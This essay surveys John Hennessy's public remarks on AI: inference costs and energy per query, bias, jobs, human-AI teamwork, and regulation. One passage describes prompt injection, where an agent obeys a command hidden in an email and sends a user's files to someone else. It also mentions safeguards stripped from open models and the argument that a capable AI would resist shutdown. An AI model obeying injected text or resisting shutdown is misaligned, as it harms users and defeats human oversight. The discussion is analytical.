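Hennessy's most widely repeated figure about AI comes from a February 2023 interview with Reuters, shortly after the Bard announcement. He said that an exchange with an LLM probably cost ten times as much as a standard keyword search, but he expected the expense to fall quickly (*For tech giants, AI like Bing and Bard poses billion-dollar search problem*, Reuters, carried by Inquirer Business, 2023). Both statements are the reporter's paraphrase. Reuters quoted him directly as saying "It's inference costs you have to drive down" and calling this "a couple year problem at worst".

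Google handled 3.3 trillion searches in 2022 at about a fifth of a cent each, or $6.6 billion in all, according to figures from the bank Morgan Stanley in the same article. At ten times that rate, the same number of LLM exchanges would have cost $66 billion. The extra $59 billion is about equal to Alphabet's net income for that year.

Google would not need an LLM for every search, since many people only want a link to a particular site. Morgan Stanley assumed that a chatbot would answer half of the queries in 50 words each, and estimated the added cost at $6 billion by 2024. Using Hennessy's ratio, the added cost would be about $30 billion. The bank's estimate comes to about 0.36 cents per search when spread over half of the 2022 searches, so an LLM answer would cost a little under three times as much as an ordinary search.

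The short answers probably explain much of the difference. Ten times a fifth of a cent is two cents, close to Sam Altman's estimate of "a couple or more cents" for a ChatGPT conversation. But a conversation can include several exchanges, so Hennessy's ratio was probably somewhat high for a single short answer.

### From a cost to watt-hours

In October 2023, de Vries used Hennessy's tenfold cost ratio to estimate how much energy an LLM uses. He took the 0.3 watt-hours per search that Google had given in a 2009 blog post, multiplied it by ten, and got about 3 watt-hours per LLM interaction.

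One weakness of the calculation is that the cost of an answer includes chips as well as electricity, so ten times the cost need not mean ten times the energy. Another is that the figure for a search was 14 years old. De Vries also had a separate estimate, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, of how many servers ChatGPT needed. Running them all at full power would take 2.9 watt-hours per request, which he treated as a maximum. The two results are close, which makes 3 watt-hours plausible for early 2023, but Hennessy's remark is still not a measurement of energy.

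Later accounts dropped these details. Physics Today's *Will AI's growth create an explosion of energy consumption* adapted de Vries's chart, with a caption about AI searches needing more than ten times as much electricity as ordinary searches. Science News' *Generative AI is an energy hog* applies the tenfold ratio to ChatGPT and credits the International Energy Agency. The server estimate gives the same ratio, so the figure may not always come from Hennessy.

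*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, a 2025 paper by Elsworth, Huang and colleagues at Google, wrongly describes de Vries's figure of 3 watt-hours as a calculation from hardware specifications and assumptions about prompt length. De Vries multiplied a ratio from Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, by a number from Google's blog.

Elsworth and colleagues measured the electricity used to answer prompts in Google's Gemini app and found that the median text prompt in May 2025 took 0.24 watt-hours, less than a tenth of de Vries's estimate. Their figure includes idle machines and cooling but not training. Because it is a median, it also doesn't reflect how much electricity a small number of very demanding prompts might use. Estimates for ChatGPT that year were similar, at about 0.3 watt-hours from the research group Epoch AI and 0.34 from Altman,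 who did not explain his method.

The low figure for 2025 doesn't prove de Vries was wrong about 2023. Google reported that energy per median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, which implies about 8 watt-hours in May 2024, well above his estimate. Better models accounted for a 23-fold reduction. Some of that may reflect a move to smaller models, as Hennessy had recommended, because Google's figure is the average for whichever model serves the median prompt.

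Hennessy's forecast that costs would fall within a couple of years therefore looks accurate for the electricity used by a single answer. A human brain running at the 20 watts he cites uses 0.24 watt-hours in about 43 seconds, so a computer may already need less energy than a person to write a short reply. Total electricity use can still rise. De Vries warned that greater efficiency makes AI worth using for more things, and an agent that works for hours on one request uses far more computing than a chatbot answering a question.

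## The risks he names and the regulation he favours

Hennessy has discussed AI's costs in far more detail than its dangers. His published warnings are mostly short answers to interviewers, and nearly all concern harm that current systems already cause or could soon cause.

| Concern | Date | Form of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and toxic answers | February 2023 | His own words |
| Bias and copyright | Later in 2023 | Organiser's report, with quotations |
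| Unreliable code | 2023 and probably late 2025 | Organiser's report; interview transcript |
| Misinformation | Probably early 2025 | His own essay |
| Fewer entry-level jobs | September 2025 | Reporter's paraphrase |
| Inflated company valuations | Probably late 2025 | Interview transcript |
| Autonomous agents and open models | April 2026 | Podcast show notes |

### Bias, copyright and misinformation

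At TDK Ventures' 2023 event, Hennessy distinguished societal bias from algorithmic bias. Societal bias comes from the data, so a model asked about race and income will reproduce the inequalities in American records. Algorithmic bias arises when the model exaggerates the bias in the data.

He then argued that a machine's bias is easier to deal with than a person's. "At least with AI, I can test for bias," he said, and he asked the audience to imagine giving jurors such a test before a trial. He has a point, since an auditor can give a model thousands of pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's race, which would be impractical with a loan officer. But the auditor needs access to the model and has to know which groups to compare. A biased model can also repeat its mistake at every bank that uses it.

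*Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024), which Hennessy co-wrote, points out that deleting race from the data does not fix bias. A model can often infer race from other details, and removing it sometimes makes the bias worse.

On copyright, Hennessy asked whether people who use a model should pay those whose work trained it, but he didn't answer. He did name the technical obstacle: "there's no clear linkage" between the training data and any particular answer. Each text slightly changes the model's parameters during training, and nothing records which texts contributed to which sentence. This rules out a simple royalty per use, but a developer could still pay a flat fee to train on somebody's work.

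In his new-year essay, Hennessy described misinformation, deliberate disinformation and biased decisions as threats to civic debate, and added that AI could help to detect false material. Such detection is difficult, as Cuéllar and colleagues show. An OpenAI tool recognised 98% of images made by the company's own generator but did worse on images from other companies' software. Forgers could also keep altering a picture until a public detector passed it. The paper therefore proposes that international organisations keep the detectors private, much as sports bodies control drug testing.

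### Jobs

According to Sun, Hennessy said in September 2025 that demand for entry-level workers could fall as productivity rises, especially in software. He had been more optimistic in the essay, where he complained that fears about jobs "dominate headlines" and noted that the number of American programmers had grown elevenfold in 50 years.

Both statements can be true. Cuéllar and colleagues explain the growth by elastic demand, meaning that customers buy much more of something when its price falls. If programmers become twice as productive and software costs half as much, employment rises only if people buy more than twice as much software. People did buy that much more software, but Americans did not eat much more when farming became more efficient, and the number of farm jobs fell by three-quarters between 1940 and 2020.

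Elastic demand doesn't guarantee jobs for beginners, though. A software company could employ more people overall and still hire fewer graduates if AI does the simple tasks on which graduates used to learn. The paper's main remedy is an AI system that could, within three to six months, teach a low-paid worker a skill worth another $15,000 a year. The paper concedes that retraining adults has a poor record.

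Hennessy also told The Stanford Review that there might be a bubble in the valuations of AI companies, particularly private ones without a working business model. He did not think there was a bubble in what the technology could do.

### Agents, open models and loss of control

Hennessy's podcast interview with Stephen Ibaraki came out on 18 April 2026 (The Brand Called You, *AI, Leadership, and the Future*, 2026). The producers' show notes summarise excitement and concern about agents such as OpenClaw, a narrowing gap between open and proprietary models, and security risks, but they do not separate Hennessy's statements from his host's.

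OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and acts on its own initiative. Krebs on Security (2026) warns that such tools make data and code harder to tell apart. An LLM receives both its owner's instructions and the emails it has to read as text, so the agent can mistake a command in an email for an instruction from its owner. A chatbot deceived this way gives a bad answer, but an agent might send the user's files to someone else.

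Open models add a different problem. Anyone can download their weights and remove the safeguards, and the developer can't take the copies back. As open models catch up with the leading companies' models, a dangerous ability found in one of those models will reach everybody sooner.

Hennessy has said very little in public about loss of control, the possibility that people will be unable to correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. His clearest remark came at the TDK Ventures event, where he forecast human-level AI within a decade but said this "doesn't mean that AI will start replicating itself, unplugging humans, and replacing them." He was right that human-level ability does not by itself imply a takeover. But people who fear a takeover usually argue that a capable system with almost any long-term goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not achieve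 the goal once it was off. Hennessy does not address that argument in the published account of his talk.

The chapter on the ethics and regulation of AI takes up less than two minutes of *In conversation with ... John Hennessy*, a 2024 podcast from Elsevier and Rafael Bras that lasts over an hour.

Some of his colleagues are more direct. Kanchwala reports in *'We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate'* that James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, warned in October 2026 that existential risks must be taken seriously.

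### AI as an amplifier

Hennessy's preferred answer to many of these worries is to keep a person involved. He liked to call generative AI an "amplifier" of human ability because "you're not really replacing it" (February 2023 transcript published by DeWitt).

By 2025 he was making a stronger claim. He told The Stanford Review that a physician with an AI assistant is better at diagnosis than either alone, and that there were many similar examples, including in coding. He had said the same about tutors that September. His 2023 claim was only that people do better with AI than without it. The later claim also requires them to do better than the AI alone, which becomes harder as the AI improves.

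Suppose a doctor gets 80% of yes-or-no diagnoses right, an AI system gets 90% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 26% of cases, and the AI will be right in about 69% of those disagreements. A doctor who always accepts the AI's answer adds nothing. To beat the AI alone, the doctor must choose correctly in more than 69% of the disagreements. If the AI improves to 98%, that threshold rises to about 92%.

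About a year before Hennessy made his claim to The Stanford Review, he co-authored a paper with Cuéllar and others that cites medical evidence on both sides of it. In one study, clinicians diagnosed 86% of skin cancers correctly with AI's help, up from 81% without it. In another, LLMs did better on their own. The paper suggests that people need better ways of working with AI.

A later Swedish trial of breast screening, with about 106,000 women, supports the more modest version. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it (Gommers and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, January 2026). The trial did not test AI working alone.

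The tutoring studies in the 2024 paper do not test Hennessy's claim either. In one school trial, AI advice to human tutors improved results by 4% overall and by 9% for the lower-rated tutors. In a Harvard trial, students learned more than twice as much from an AI tutor as from an active-learning class, and in less time. To test the claim, researchers would have to compare a human tutor, an AI tutor and the two together.

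A teacher may still be necessary to get children to study, though. According to the paper, Salman Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, said that perhaps only 15% of homes would welcome even the world's best human tutors for free. Hennessy gave a similar reason for keeping doctors when he said at the TDK Ventures event that he would want a person to tell him if he had a fatal disease. That preference does not depend on how accurately AI can diagnose disease.

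The paper cites a Microsoft study in which AI sped up programmers' work by 56%, again compared with people working unaided. AI can now do much more of the job, as METR's longer time horizons show. But a model's time horizon is the length of task at which it fails half the time, so a programmer who can spot the failures is still valuable.

In 2023 Hennessy advised, "Don't trust the code," citing work by the Stanford cryptographer Dan Boneh on programming errors that LLMs fail to recognise. According to TDK Ventures' paraphrase, he also worried that people believe the models are infallible because nobody wants to read code that somebody or something else wrote.

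### The policy paper he co-wrote

*Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* is the most detailed policy document with Hennessy's name on it, but he was one of nine authors. The others include David Patterson, Jeff Dean and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who leads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, according to the biographies that Cuéllar and colleagues published. The paper's positions are the group's, and it does not show which ones Hennessy proposed and which he merely accepted.

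Cuéllar and colleagues want a middle course between leaving AI alone and "government overregulation". They would rely mainly on existing law. Fraud is illegal with or without AI, regulators already oversee medical devices that contain it, and courts can hold a company liable for taking unreasonable risks. They suggest that careful interpretation of current law might handle 80% to 90% of the policy problems, but do not say how they arrived at the figure.

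This way of counting problems can mislead, because the remaining 10% to 20% may include the most dangerous ones. For these the paper recommends safety tests and backup systems where AI manages power grids or air traffic. It also recommends testing and design changes to stop people from removing a model's safeguards and using it to develop cyberattacks. It supports audits, but notes that existing schemes often don't make clear who is qualified to conduct them, which tests to run or what to report. It does not propose a licence for advanced models or a regulator that could block a release.

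Hennessy and his co-authors ask for public investment in research facilities so that universities can keep taking part in advanced AI. But they want philanthropists who made their money in computing to pay for their 18 research goals, with a prize of at least $1 million for each. In The Stanford Review interview, Hennessy put more emphasis on federal money. He called the campaign for a large federal investment in academic computing "crucial" and worried that cuts to research funding would weaken the American lead over China.

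The largest omission is AGI. After about a page on definitions, the authors set it aside, adding only that progress towards it might accelerate the benefits and risks they discuss. They warn that large numbers of interacting agents can behave unexpectedly, and they want methods of detecting whether a model is lying, but they have no plan for a system that resists human control. Concentrating on current and near-term AI was reasonable for one paper. It is less suitable for a policy programme, because laws written in 2025 could still be in force in 2031, the start of Hennessy's own estimated range for AGI.

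### Misuse and export controls

Hennessy stated his own views on regulation most clearly in his essay, where he wrote that society should treat misuse of AI with "the same rigor as any other unlawful activity". He asked for governance structures to make AI comply with existing laws and ethical standards, and for leaders to guard against unintended consequences through "active oversight". He did not say whether governments or companies should run these structures, or what powers the structures should have.

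Treating misuse as ordinary crime works best when the authorities can catch the offender. It works less well against an anonymous user of an open model in another country, and it hardly applies when an AI agent does damage that nobody intended. Active oversight might prevent such damage, but only if the overseers can intervene before it happens.

Hennessy told The Stanford Review that US export controls, which are meant to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, could make sense in the short term but were "not good in the long term because they encourage other people to innovate". A company that cannot buy the best foreign chips has a strong reason to develop its own, and the controls protect its market from foreign competition. On this view, the controls give the United States more time, which is useful only if it uses that time for research.

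How long controls work matters a great deal. If AGI is five to ten years away, as Hennessy thinks, controls that work for five years might cover most of the period in which a lead is most valuable. He did not say what length of time he considers short.

### The comparison with car safety

In its April 2026 show notes, TBCY mentions a need for balanced regulation "similar to automobile safety evolution" but does not elaborate. The argument might follow the history in the 2024 paper. American governments built roads, installed traffic lights and licensed drivers in the first half of the 20th century. Federal safety and emissions standards for the cars themselves began in the 1960s.

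This history is a guide to AI only if AI fails in roughly the same way as cars. Cars spread before anybody understood all their dangers. When they failed, the harm was visible and limited, since a crash injures the people nearby and leaves a wreck to examine. Regulators could therefore learn from accidents and write better rules while the public kept the benefits.

Most of the harms Hennessy names fit these premises fairly well. A biased lending model or a faulty program leaves evidence, and an investigator can often trace the cause. The comparison is much weaker for loss of control, because society might not get a second attempt. Hennessy has hardly discussed that risk. Even cars do not fit perfectly, since exhaust fumes did their damage gradually and without a crash.

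Speed is another difficulty. Demis Hassabis told a Stanford audience that AI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution in a tenth of the time, according to the transcript from McDowell (2026). In his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he rejects comparisons between AGI and ordinary breakthroughs, including the internet. A carmaker can also recall a dangerous car, but a developer cannot recall an open AI model.

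Early rules may be badly wrong, which is the best argument for waiting. Hassabis himself said at Stanford that a rule written two years earlier would almost certainly be the wrong one by now, and that leading scientists would not agree on a short list of necessary checks. Cuéllar and colleagues add that people rarely foresee a technology's side effects before it is widely used; their main example is social networking. These are reasons to revise rules frequently, which a regulator can do without waiting for a disaster.

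### Hassabis's plan and the rules Google faces

In July 2026, Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body to address both problems. Deutscher (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*, reports that companies would submit advanced models for review 30 days before general release. The body would update its tests every quarter and check for deception and for dangerous skills in cybersecurity and biology. Reviews would be voluntary at first and might later become compulsory. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

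He discussed the plan with the White House, European officials and rival laboratories. He thinks companies need outside coordination because a company that takes longer to make a model safe loses ground to competitors that don't. Hennessy has published nothing comparable. The 2024 paper's only advice on international cooperation is that governments balance it against national interests.

Google's own position is closer to that paper's, since its *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* also argues for a middle way between over-regulation and no regulation. Frazier and Walker (2026), in *Google's Kent Walker on Regulating Frontier AI*, explain that the plan would rely on existing law for widely used, less capable systems and on an industry-based body under a federal agency for the most advanced ones. The proposal for such a body goes beyond anything Hennessy has publicly supported,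 although his last dated remarks on regulation came three months before Walker explained the plan.

States have started to regulate companies such as Google. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois will add annual independent audits in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). Incident reports fit the car comparison because they help regulators learn from failures. For the Illinois audits, someone will have to settle the questions about testing that the 2024 paper left open.

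Hennessy does not endorse a particular bill in any of these talks, interviews or writings. News reports about the main open letter of 2026, *We Must Act Now*, do not name him either. The letter calls for guardrails and institutions to steer AI's effect on the economy. Ajay Agrawal, one of its organisers, said in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement (2026), "We cannot afford to wait for the full transformation to arrive." *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* (Deutscher, 2026) names Dean among the signatories. Hennessy may still have signed, because the reports name only a few signatories and there were nearly 2,000 within days, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).
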